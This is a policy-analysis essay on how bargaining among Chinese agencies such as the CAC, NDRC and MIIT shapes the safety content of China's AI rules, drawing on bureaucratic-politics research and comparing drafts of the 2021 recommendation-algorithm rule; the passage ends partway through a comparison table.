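# How bargaining between Chinese agencies shapes the safety content of AI rules

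## The agencies that write China's AI rules and how a rule is made

China has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Several party and state agencies write the rules. The internet regulator oversees online content, the planning and industry ministries promote growth, and the police maintain public order. Since 2021 these agencies have issued binding rules on subjects including recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. A national AI law was still in preparation in late 2026. The content of each rule depends partly on bargaining among the agencies. Most of that bargaining is private, so outsiders have to infer it from the draft, the final text and the list of agencies that signed the rule.

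Bargaining between agencies affects how far Chinese rules address catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems, alongside older concerns such as forbidden speech and fraud. The vocabulary makes this harder to judge.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety (preventing accidents) or security (protecting against threats), so translators have to choose from context. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that China must make AI *anquan*, reliable, and controllable. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) translates the word as "safe [or secure]" because either reading is possible.

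In the early AI rules, "safety" mostly meant content security, the control of politically or socially prohibited output. Frontier risk is a separate concern. It is the risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI, such as loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, dates the change in Chinese debate to after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when a growing number of senior academics with government ties began to speak of catastrophic risks. Official wording stayed ambiguous. In July 2024 a meeting of the party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some readers took this as a commitment on frontier risk, but the Chinese wording could also mean a tighter system of content control.

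### Who does what

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is the fullest public account of the agencies. He wrote it after the US and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. He warns that turf wars between the agencies are very hard to understand from outside and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The table takes most duties and reporting lines from it. The column on gains and losses is an inference from each agency's job.

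| Agency | Main job | What it gains or loses from AI rules | Party body or leader above it | Technical arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet, data and online content | Gains filing, testing and enforcement powers; could lose its lead if attention moves away from content | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (chair: Cai Qi) | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee; CNCERT, a cybersecurity coordination centre |
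| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; leads the "AI+" programme to spread AI through it | Gains a say over regulators; loses if rules depress investment | Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission (chair: Xi Jinping); Vice Premiers Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng | National Data Administration |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Oversees industry and telecoms | Gains standards and testing work; loses if compliance slows its industries | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT); industry standards bodies |
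| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Sets research strategy and funds major projects | Gains when rules reach into research; has lost ground since 2023 | Central Science and Technology Commission (chair: Ding Xuexiang) | Expert committees on AI governance |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Runs the national police | Gains powers against misuse; carries the work of enforcement | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Police research institutes |
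| Ministry of Commerce | Handles trade and export controls | Gains a say over which technology leaves the country; loses if controls hurt exports | The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang | None with a prominent part in AI rules |

The State Council, China's cabinet, is above the ministries. It issued the national AI development plan of 2017 and the AI+ plan of 2025. It gives political direction and approval, but Sheehan finds that it rarely works on the details of regulatory requirements. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, passes laws. Neither body was directly involved in making the first AI rules, but both will have the power to block the national AI law.

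### The CAC as party office and state regulator

The CAC grew out of the propaganda system. In May 2011 the State Council's General Office set up a small internet office inside the council's information office, which was the government name for the party's external propaganda office. In 2014 the internet office merged with the staff of a new party leading group on cybersecurity, and in 2018 the party upgraded that group to a commission. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese digital policy, traces this history and its legal result. A State Council notice of March 2018 describes the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and places it among the bodies directly under the party's Central Committee. The same staff can therefore act as a party office and also fine companies as a state regulator.

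This status gives the CAC access to senior officials. It houses the secretariat of the cyberspace commission, which brings together the heads of the important party and state bodies, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Kuo (2023) in *In a League of Its Own*. Xi chaired the commission at the time, but Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has since taken over. An ordinary ministry has no comparable office at the centre of its own field. An earlier DigiChina article, *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, argued that the 2018 upgrade would strengthen party supervision of cyberspace despite the power struggles of lower-level bodies.

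It also raises doubt about the CAC's legal authority to issue departmental rules, its main instrument. Until 2023, the law on lawmaking allowed only State Council agencies to issue such rules. The data and cybersecurity laws refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", without the word "other", which suggests that the CAC is not one of them. A 2023 amendment extended the power to bodies that national law designates. *NPC 2023* (2023), by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a party entity with a nominal state identity. The amendment's wording appears to fit the CAC equally well, since several laws give it powers by name.

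The CAC is also less transparent than its fellow regulators. DigiChina found that, as of 2022, the agency published no annual rule-making agenda, no budget and no full account of its internal structure. When it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion that year, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

The CAC dominated AI regulation during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that this lead might weaken as attention moved to driverless cars, finance or frontier research, where controlling online content matters less. In 2026 he wrote that the CAC had begun to adapt. Over about two years, its subordinate bodies had taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and extreme risks such as loss of control, and TC260 had set up a working group on AI *anquan*.

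### The NDRC's unpublished role

Before 2023 the NDRC's main role in AI policy was planning computing infrastructure. Then ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, at a time when the economy was weak. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. After these two shocks, according to Sheehan, the top leadership reconsidered the balance between control and development and "apparently" assigned the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries.

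The evidence for the NDRC's coordinating role is thin. The leadership never announced the role, and Sheehan does not know how it works. He has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group across the government but could not confirm it, and he calls the effectiveness of the coordination unclear. The Carnegie Endowment describes the NDRC's rise with more confidence, as a challenge to the CAC's dominance, but Sheehan works at Carnegie, so the two accounts are hardly independent. It is public that the NDRC signed the 2023 rule on generative AI, directly after the CAC, and that it leads the implementation of AI+. These facts show that the NDRC has had a larger part in AI policy since 2023. It is not known whether it can settle a dispute between, say, the CAC and the MIIT.

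The NDRC has a clear interest in the outcome. The People's Daily reporter Liu Zhiqiang (刘志强, 2026) recorded in *发挥宏观政策集成效应，努力实现“十五五”良好开局* that an NDRC official, at a briefing on 20 October 2026, listed more than 10 billion cumulative worldwide downloads of Chinese open-source AI models among the economy's achievements for the first three quarters. A rule that made it harder to release such models would hold down a figure that the NDRC presents as a success.

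### The reorganisation of 2023

In March 2023 the party announced that it was creating a Central Science and Technology Commission and that MOST would house its office, much as the CAC serves the cyberspace commission. The ministry handed over side duties, such as agricultural technology, to concentrate on strategy, technologies that foreign suppliers can cut off, and reform of the research system. People in China describe the ministry to Sheehan as their version of the White House science office.

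The MOST led the early work on AI. It led the implementation of the 2017 plan, and an expert committee connected to it published governance principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. The norms held that humans should keep control over AI, so they are among the earliest official Chinese texts to touch on loss of human control, now considered a frontier risk. In 2023 Sheehan expected the new commission to strengthen the ministry's role in AI governance. In his later account, the MOST advises the top leaders, but its role in domestic regulation is now largely indirect. The MOST had begun the work on ethics reviews, but the MIIT took the lead when a regulation on them reached its final form in 2025.

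The same reforms created the National Data Administration, which sits under the NDRC and promotes the use of data in the economy. It took over some of the CAC's authority over data, where the CAC had focused on restriction. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise.

### From law to voluntary framework

An agency that wants to put a safety requirement in writing can choose among several instruments, which differ considerably in force. The Legislation Law, available in English as China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), ranks the first three listed below, and the others fall outside its hierarchy.

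| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the constitution ranks higher | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Binding; ranks above departmental rules | Regulations that implement the data laws |
| Departmental rule | One or more central agencies | Binding; all departmental rules rank equally | The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms |
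| Normative document, such as opinions or notices | Agencies, alone or together | Guides officials; not legally enforceable by itself | The 2021 guiding opinions on algorithms |
| Technical standard | TC260 and other standards committees | Depends largely on the rule or test that refers to it | Testing standards for generative AI |
| Voluntary framework | Bodies such as TC260 and CNCERT | None in law; can guide later standards | AI Safety Governance Framework |

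Most binding AI requirements so far are departmental rules, which are limited by Article 91 of the Legislation Law. Such a rule must be based on a law or on a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without that basis, it may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies or expand the issuing agency's powers. A regulator that wanted to require developers to test their models for loss of control would therefore need a basis in existing law. The Cybersecurity Law and the two data laws of 2021 provide a basis for rules about networks, content and personal data. They are a less obvious basis for rules about dangerous capabilities, which is one reason a national AI law would matter.

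Party documents often precede the rules, though they are not part of this hierarchy. According to Sheehan, the party first called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a Central Committee outline of December 2020, a year before the first binding rule.

### How agencies make a departmental rule

The State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017) set out the procedure. The State Council's complete Chinese text (国务院, 2017) is the source for the later steps.

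A rule begins when a unit inside an agency applies to start a project. The agency's legal office draws up an annual plan that lists each rule, the unit that will draft it and the completion date. The agency must publish this plan, but the CAC had not been doing so as of 2022. Outsiders may therefore first learn of a CAC rule when the draft appears.

The agency then drafts the text and may bring in outside experts. Sheehan found that the CAC often turns to scholars from think tanks under the MIIT or the MOST, and CAICT has worked closely with the CAC on AI projects. Another ministry's specialists can therefore shape a text before their ministry has taken a formal position on it.

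If a draft affects the duties of other departments, the drafters must consult them fully. If they cannot agree, the drafters must explain the disagreement when they submit the text for legal review. This explanation would show what each department wanted. The regulations allow the legal office to publish the text under review with its explanation, but do not require it to.

The public sees a draft for comment before the rule is final. The comment period is normally at least 30 days, although the CAC has occasionally allowed less. The draft may carry only one agency's name. For example, the CAC alone released the generative AI draft in April 2023, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final version.

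The agency's legal office then checks the draft against higher law and other rules. It can send the draft back if other departments seriously dispute its main provisions and the drafters have not consulted them properly. If a dispute persists, the legal office tries to mediate and then passes the matter to the agency's own leaders, so the agency is the first to arbitrate a dispute with other ministries to which it is itself a party.

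A ministerial meeting makes the final decision, and the head of the agency signs the order issuing the rule. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, though it can take effect earlier for matters such as national security. The agency files it with the State Council within 30 days of publication.

When a matter falls within the powers of two or more State Council departments, Article 92 of the Legislation Law requires them to ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or make a joint rule. Under the State Council's procedure, a rule that one department makes alone on such a matter is void. Departmental rules rank equally, so no ministry can overrule another by issuing its own. When two rules conflict, the State Council decides which applies, and it can change or annul either. An agency whose powers a draft affects can therefore bargain with its signature.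 Theories of bureaucratic bargaining start from this kind of mutual dependence.

The other route is an administrative regulation, which moves disagreements between departments up to the State Council. The State Council's *行政法规制定程序条例* (国务院, 2017), which sets the procedure for these regulations, requires a department to apply for a place in the annual legislative plan. The drafters pass on dissenting views to the State Council's legal office, and the premier signs the final regulation. The titles reflect the difference in rank, since only the State Council's texts may be called *tiaoli* (条例, "regulations"), while departments must use titles such as "provisions" or "measures".

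A law must also go through the legislature's own procedure. The sponsor of a bill must explain how the drafters handled major disagreements. If wide disagreement holds up a bill for two years, the legislature's leaders may end deliberation on it.

### What signatures show

When several agencies issue a rule together, their heads all sign it and the order bears the lead agency's serial number. The first name listed is therefore solid evidence of which agency was in charge. According to the Carnegie Endowment, signature order on major regulations is also one measure of influence in the Chinese system, with consequences for budgets and careers. This is why the NDRC's second place on the generative AI rule drew attention.

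The NDRC's second place among the signatories could simply reflect protocol. The CAC, the MIIT, the MPS and the market regulator signed the 2021 algorithm rules in that order, and the first three kept the same order on the 2022 deepfake rules. That order matches the State Council's standing list of its departments, which puts the NDRC ahead of the education, science, industry and police ministries. The NDRC's decision to sign is stronger evidence, because it signed neither of the earlier rules. Changes in which agencies sign from one rule to the next are more informative than the order of the names after the first.

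### The NDRC's policy-consistency evaluations

The NDRC has another possible lever, which the party calls the evaluation of consistency with macro-policy orientation. The idea goes back to the second half of 2021, when policies that seemed sensible individually, such as the ban on private tutoring and the environmental inspections, had together hurt the economy. A senior party economic official warned of a "fallacy of composition". NDRC deputy secretary-general Yuan Da told reporters in January 2024 that the mechanism dated from 2022 and examined new policies for their effect on the economy and public expectations. Global Times (2024) reported that he wanted more measures that support growth and employment, and prudence about "contractionary and restrictive measures". Premier Li Qiang made a similar appeal in remarks published by Beijing Review, and added that the assessment should cover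 non-economic policies. AI safety rules would count as non-economic policies.

Only one account indicates how much power this gives the NDRC. *Reading between the lines of CEWC Report* (Liu 2023) cites an anonymous economist at a state think tank, who said that agencies now evaluate their documents internally and then send them to the NDRC for a final review. A colleague who reposted the article called this a de facto veto. An NDRC statement from August 2023, which Liu quotes, confirms that the evaluation covers both the content and the timing of a document before its release, but does not mention a final review or a veto. Sources also differ on which documents are evaluated. The economist referred to *guifanxing wenjian* (规范性文件), the normative documents that rank below departmental rules, while Carnegie writes that the evaluations cover new regulations. If the economist used the term precisely,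 the procedure might not apply to the binding AI rules.

The leadership has kept widening the evaluation. The annual economic conference of December 2025 applied it to existing policies as well as new ones, according to *增强宏观政策取向一致性和有效性* (Zhang Youguo 张友国, 2026). In March 2026 the aim of consistency entered statute, in Article 25 of a law on national development plans. The article mentions neither an evaluation nor a right of veto. Wei's comparison of the drafts in *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) shows that science and technology joined the list of policies to coordinate only in the final text. In *协同有效打好宏观政策“组合拳”* (2026), an article in the official Economic Daily (经济日报), the head of China's society for macroeconomics was still urging departments in December 2026 to break down the barriers between them, which suggests that the barriers remained.

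The evaluation probably works against AI safety rules, because Yuan's criteria were growth, expectations and employment, and a rule that restrains developers is harder to justify on those grounds than one that leaves them alone. However, none of these statements mentions a specific AI rule, and outsiders can only infer from the drafts whether the evaluation ever softened one.

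## What research on bureaucratic bargaining predicts, and how drafts can test it

*Policy Making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988), a study of energy policy, set out the theory of fragmented authoritarianism. According to the theory, several agencies share authority below the top leadership, and none can give orders to the others. A new policy therefore needs their agreement, and its content changes as they bargain. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) called the theory the most durable framework for studying Chinese politics.

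The theory is much older than China's AI rules, but it suggests how a draft rule is likely to change before it becomes final. Other explanations, such as company lobbying, predict some of the same changes.

### Why the agencies bargain

Economic reform in the 1980s gave foreign scholars access to Chinese officials, mostly in the agencies that ran the economy. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton 1992) collects the resulting research. Lieberthal's introduction attributes bargaining between agencies to how the state ranks its units and divides work among them. Ministries and provinces all have the same rank, so a minister cannot give orders to another minister or a provincial governor. A project that involves several of them needs the consent of each.

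The reforms also made agencies more willing to argue. Leaders became less likely to purge or demote officials whose proposals failed. Leaders also asked for feasibility studies, which each agency could fill with evidence for its own project. Many agencies and local governments gained money outside the central budget, which made them less dependent on their superiors.

In a chapter in the same volume, David Lampton writes that bargaining is most likely when two or more agencies of similar strength need each other's cooperation but cannot compel it or persuade a senior leader to compel it for them. Leaders may stay out because they disagree among themselves, lack the knowledge to decide, or do not care. Decisions then come slowly, and leaders often approve a project "in principle" while the details remain open. They approved the Three Gorges Dam this way in 1958 and again in 1984, yet in early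 1989 a vice-premier still ruled out starting work within five years.

In another chapter, Susan Shirk describes a system she calls management by exception. If the agencies at one level agree, the level above automatically approves their decision. If they disagree, the higher level decides or nothing happens. An official who holds out takes a risk, because the higher level may decide less favourably and a reputation for rigidity can damage a career. Most officials therefore accept less than they wanted. Large changes tend to shrink or stall, since every agency has to accept them. The army, for example, first proposed restoring military ranks in 1980 but restored them only in 1988, after a compromise that gave retired officers medals instead of formal ranks.

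### An example: the height of the Danjiangkou Dam

Lampton's account of the Danjiangkou Dam describes the bargaining process in detail. The State Council approved the dam in 1958 to control floods on the Han River, which threatened the city of Wuhan. The planned height was 175 metres. A higher dam would supply more electricity and irrigation water but flood more land and displace more people.

In 1965 the planners, who wanted to limit these costs, chose a dam height of 152 metres and a water level of 145 metres. The provinces of Hubei and Henan, which shared the reservoir, wanted a higher dam. In 1966 the central government compromised by approving a height of 162 metres but keeping the water at 145 metres until officials had found homes for the displaced people.

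The two provinces then had to bargain with each other. Hubei would receive most of the electricity and flood protection, while Henan would see few benefits and many of its residents displaced. Henan was the poorer province, but it could delay the project, and each year of delay meant more floods and power shortages for Hubei. Hubei eventually agreed to take 80,000 of Henan's displaced people, and the provinces signed an agreement on electricity, water and resettlement.

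The central government and local officials disagreed even on the number of displaced people. The central government, which paid local authorities for each person, counted 356,000, while local officials counted 390,000. Lampton derives an "iron law of bargaining" from such cases: an agency almost always exaggerates how much another agency's proposal will hurt it and understates how much it will benefit.

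Agencies can compromise on a regulation by keeping a duty in the text and leaving the details to a later standard, or by replacing a measurable requirement with a vague one. Every agency can then sign, but the duty may lose much of its effect. In a study of retirement policy in the same volume, Melanie Manion found that the officials who had to carry out a vague policy tended to treat it as no policy at all.

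### The limits of the theory and the role of outsiders

Lieberthal and Lampton acknowledged that the theory rested on narrow evidence. Lieberthal divided the Chinese state into six groups of agencies and noted that most of the evidence came from the economic group. Contributors who studied education, personnel and the military found much less bargaining. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining is more likely where tangible resources are at stake, the parties need each other and the rules for deciding are unclear.

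Scholars built the theory by studying the kind of economic work that the NDRC and the MIIT do. The core party departments of the propaganda system, from which the CAC emerged, remained largely closed to researchers, and no scholar had enough access to the security agencies, which include the MPS, to report on bargaining there. For AI rules, the theory is therefore a better guide to disputes over compliance costs or testing work than to disputes over forbidden speech.

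Mertha added people from outside the responsible agencies to the account of bureaucratic bargaining. These policy entrepreneurs, as he calls them, include journalists, campaigners and officials with only a marginal connection to an issue. His main case is a plan for 13 hydropower stations on the Nu River in Yunnan province. The NDRC approved the plan in two days in August 2003, and the power company tried to get State Council approval before a law on environmental impact assessment took effect that December. An official at the environmental regulator who opposed the plan felt isolated and turned to an activist. Campaign groups, scholars and the press joined in, and Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project in February 2004.

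Outside pressure had mixed results. Sichuan province cancelled the Yangliuhu dam after opponents presented it as a threat to a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. At Pubugou, also in Sichuan, between 50,000 and 100,000 people occupied the site to protest about compensation. They delayed construction by a year, and a police crackdown followed. Mertha attributes the difference largely to whether opponents found a persuasive and politically acceptable way to present the issue. All three disputes took place before Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, so they are weaker evidence about what outsiders can achieve now.

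### Centralisation under Xi

Xi has moved many decisions into party commissions and promoted "top-level design", in which the centre plans a reform as a whole. In *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, Lim (2021) examined whether this had made the theory obsolete, using as his test case military-civil fusion, a policy of linking the defence and civilian industries. Xi became chair of a new commission for it in January 2017, whereas the previous leadership had failed to create even a coordinating body between the government and the military.

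The policy threatened about a dozen defence conglomerates that controlled everything from research to procurement in their fields. The NDRC, the military and the regulator of state-owned companies still appeared to want different things. Lim concluded that the evidence did not yet show that fragmentation had ended. He argued that the theory should give more weight to hierarchy and to relations between leaders and officials.

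Other scholars have proposed new names for the combination of central power and divided agencies. Brødsgaard prefers "integrated fragmentation". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* uses "flexible authoritarianism" for a system in which leaders set broad goals and officials act freely within unwritten limits. That article is about foreign policy, which involves different agencies and interests than AI regulation does.

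The original theory allowed for strong leaders. Lieberthal found that power was most fragmented between the ministries and the provinces and highly concentrated above them. Shirk observed that agencies hold out longer when leaders are divided, because each hopes a leader will back it. If she is right, a dominant leader should make agencies settle sooner, on terms closer to what they think he wants. They would still bargain, but outsiders would see fewer disputes.

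Xi does not seem to have decided the details of the early AI rules himself. Sheehan noted in 2023 that state media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but had not done so for these rules. Xi had given feedback on plans to restrict private tutoring and had decided to cancel the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, but on AI he had set general priorities and left the agencies to work out the requirements.

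### Three predictions for AI rules

Costly duties should become weaker when economic agencies join in issuing a rule. An agency responsible for an industry has reason to resist duties that slow the industry, and the need for consensus lets it do so. Chinese reformers faced this kind of resistance in the 1980s. According to Shirk, they won over the heavy-industry ministries partly through contracts that guaranteed them investment and let them sell their surplus at market prices. Drafters of an AI rule could weaken a duty by deleting it, applying it to fewer companies, only encouraging compliance or postponing the details. The prediction would be wrong if duties on developers stayed as strict after the NDRC or the MIIT signed.

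If bargaining shapes a rule, each signatory should also add clauses that serve its own work. Lampton describes a tactic of enlarging a project until every agency that could block it gets "a little something". In a regulation, the police might gain the power to inspect and the industry ministry a role in writing standards. Such a clause is evidence of bargaining only if it was missing from the draft. If it was already there, the agency may have had to sign because the draft covered its field.

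This research predicts that a risk no agency is responsible for will stay in non-binding text. Agencies speak for the interests in their charge, so a concern without an agency has no one to defend it when others object to the cost. Shirk connects the long underinvestment in farming after 1953 with the leadership's decision that year to set up more than ten ministries for industry and only one for agriculture. Similarly, Mertha writes that an individual official in an earthquake bureau can safely criticise a dam on geological grounds because earthquakes are part of the job.

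When China wrote its first AI rules, no agency's main job was to prevent loss of control over AI. The theory therefore predicts that the subject would appear in ethical principles and voluntary frameworks, which impose no enforceable duties. It also predicts that this would change if an agency took up the subject to gain powers or budget. Bodies under the CAC have begun to work on extreme risks, so binding duties should eventually follow if the theory is right.

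### Other explanations

Sheehan's "policy funnel" places bargaining among several influences on a rule. It has four layers:

- **Real-world conditions** create a problem and limit the possible responses. The release of ChatGPT is an example.
- **Xi's views and party ideology** determine how officials understand the problem.
- **The "world of ideas"** is the debate among scholars, journalists, technical experts and companies, which produces proposals and weakens or eliminates others.
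- **The party and state agencies** turn the surviving ideas into a regulation.

A proposal can move back and forth between the layers. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) follows the clauses of the first two AI rules back to their origins. Sheehan found that journalists and scholars raised concerns about delivery workers and that technology companies influenced the terminology, so the rules were not simply orders from the top. Some clauses came from people whom no agency represented, which the original bargaining theory does not explain well. Sheehan also suggested in 2023 that debate on AI was unusually open because ministries had not yet spent decades defending their positions.

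Singer and Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, explain changes over time by a cycle of control and growth. In their account, Chinese leaders favour growth when they think the country is behind in technology and tighten control when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the period since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy | Leading agency |
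|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment and few rules | MOST |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in key areas | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021, after a weak 2020 | Binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes; heavy fines for technology companies | CAC |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Weak | Lighter requirements and more support for developers | CAC and NDRC |
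| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Confident, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model | Weak | Rapid adoption of AI alongside new labelling rules | Unclear as of July 2025 |

Singer and Sheehan regard the Crossroads era as the first in which technological confidence and the economy point in opposite directions. The Go-Go era does not fit that claim well, since the economy was growing quickly while leaders still saw China as behind. Policy was permissive in those years, which suggests technological confidence mattered more than growth. The cycle's effects are also hard to separate from those of bargaining, because the leading agency changed along with the policy. The NDRC may have softened rules, or the leadership may have chosen softer rules and given the NDRC a larger role for the same reason.

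The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese state has little commitment to strict regulation because it makes AI policy while also investing in AI companies, supplying them with data and buying their products. In her view, recent AI rules give the public little protection and largely signal support for the industry, though control of information stays strict. Her explanation depends less on differences between agencies, but it is partly compatible with the bargaining theory because she also sees lawmaking as a way for agencies with different aims to reach a compromise.

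Zhang gives another reason why catastrophic risks might stay out of binding rules. She expects the government to act decisively once a danger is obvious, because failure would damage the party's legitimacy. But the risks were still uncertain when she wrote in 2024, and she warned that leaders might recognise the harm too late to reverse it. If she is right, making an agency responsible for these risks would not be enough to produce binding duties.

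The explanations predict different patterns, which the table sets out.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining between agencies | Duties change where they affect a signatory's industry or powers | A new clause gives a particular agency work or protects its field |
| Leadership direction | Several rules change in the same direction at about the same time | A speech or party decision used similar wording beforehand |
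| Company lobbying | The duties that cost companies most become lighter | Companies had asked for the same changes |
| Expert advice | Unworkable duties become practical, and new concerns enter the text | Scholars had published similar wording |
| Cycle of control and growth | Rules soften when China seems behind and tighten when it seems strong | Rules with different signatories change together |
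| Zhang's account | Content controls stay strict while other duties soften | Duties soften even where no economic agency signs |

### What a comparison of drafts can show

Comparing two versions of a rule shows which words changed, between which dates, and which agencies gained a named power. It rarely shows who asked for a change, because agencies do not normally publish their comments on each other's drafts.

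Comparing drafts can show that a provision disappeared without showing why, as an example from investment law illustrates. Many Chinese internet companies raised foreign money through variable interest entities, which use contracts to get around limits on foreign ownership. Zhang recounts that a 2015 draft law would have imposed stricter controls on these structures, but the final 2019 law left those controls out. Investors took the omission as a sign that the government would tolerate the practice. The companies clearly benefited, but the texts don't show whether the controls were dropped because ministries disagreed, companies lobbied or leaders worried about investment.

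Timing also makes it hard to tell why a duty in an AI rule was softened. Other agencies usually sign only the final version, so they join during the same period in which companies and scholars comment on the CAC's draft. A softer duty in the final version could reflect the economic agencies' influence, the public comments, or both, so the NDRC's signature doesn't show that the NDRC softened it.

The published draft may also come late in the bargaining, after the CAC has already made concessions to other agencies. An unchanged clause could therefore mean that no one objected, or that objectors got their changes before publication. A very strict draft could be an opening position from which the CAC expected to retreat, in line with Lampton's observation that agencies overstate their case. A softer final text would then not be a defeat for the CAC.

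Given these limits, an analysis of each rule needs to answer four questions:

1. **What changed?** The comparison should identify the clause and the kind of change, such as a deletion, a narrower scope, vaguer wording or a new power. If there is no public draft, an earlier rule or standard may serve as a weaker baseline.
2. **Who signed?** The agencies on the final text may differ from those on the draft or on earlier rules. A new signatory matters most when the change falls within its field.
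3. **Who benefited?** An agency may gain powers, work or protection for its industry. Companies may gain from the same change, so a benefit to an agency is not proof that it asked for the change.
4. **What else explains it?** Party decisions, company requests, scholars' proposals and economic conditions at the time may account for the change equally well.

The strongest evidence for bargaining would be a new clause that gives a signatory a specific power and that no company, scholar or party document had proposed. A general softening during an economic slump would be much weaker evidence, because almost every explanation in the table predicts it. Interviews or leaked comments could settle some doubtful cases, but people who describe a negotiation often have an interest in how others see it.

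## The rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, 2021 to 2022

China's first two binding AI rules cover recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos and products an app shows each user, and "deep synthesis", the official term for text, images, audio and video made or altered with AI. The CAC published each draft under its own name and issued the final version with other agencies. The two rules created a registry of algorithms and extended an older security assessment to AI.

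### How a news app led to the first rule

The recommendation rule grew out of a dispute over who chooses the news. By 2016 China's most popular news app was Toutiao, which used an algorithm to pick stories that matched each reader's interests. Its owner was ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine Caijing that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, replied the same month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website criticized recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in "information cocoons" and harming creators.

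The complaints about vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements had some basis, but Sheehan considers the loss of editorial control the main cause of the party's alarm. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao used software to choose which stories to feature.

Regulators punished ByteDance before they had a specific rule. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. The CAC then built its expertise. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance led by CAICT, the MIIT's research institute, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That December the CAC issued a broad rule on online content, which told platforms to promote "positive" information and adjust their lists of trending topics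 by hand. By the time the Central Committee called for measures on both technologies in December 2020, the CAC was the obvious agency to write them.

### Workers, prices and addiction

The clause on delivery workers came from outside the CAC's usual field. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how Meituan and Ele.me, which controlled 98 percent of the food delivery market, used algorithms that set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet them. The article drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. They were led by the CAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which handles competition and consumer protection. The CAC's draft followed in August, and advisers who worked on it told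 Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted the clause.

The worker clause was already in the draft as Article 17, although Sheehan lists it among the additions to the final text. The final version added the rights to pay and rest. No labour agency signed the rule, so public pressure explains the clause better than bargaining over signatures does. Officials were less receptive to pressure from the workers themselves, and police often detained strike leaders.

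The draft also banned unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits, such as charging regular customers more. Such pricing is SAMR's field, although SAMR had not yet signed. It may have asked for the clause earlier, while the CAC was consulting other ministries. The problem has lasted, and in 2024 the four agencies that signed the final rule began a campaign against price discrimination, information cocoons and the mistreatment of gig workers, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). SAMR and the CAC issued further measures on pricing in January 2026, according to China Daily's *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (2026).

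The origin of the ban on algorithms that lead users into addiction is less clear, and Sheehan does not trace it to a particular controversy or agency. The ban was in the draft, along with a separate one for minors, and it fits the CAC's work on harmful content.

### Changes to the recommendation rule

The table compares two DigiChina translations, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) and *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The last column is an inference from each agency's job.

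| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | CAC alone (Art. 3) | CAC coordinates; telecoms, police and market regulators supervise their own fields (Art. 3) | MIIT, MPS, SAMR |
| Company systems | No mention of ethics or fraud (Art. 7) | Adds ethics reviews and measures against online fraud (Art. 7) | MPS, on fraud |
| Addiction and spending | No models that lead users to addiction or "high-value consumption" (Art. 8) | "Excessive consumption" replaces "high-value consumption" (Art. 8) | Unclear |
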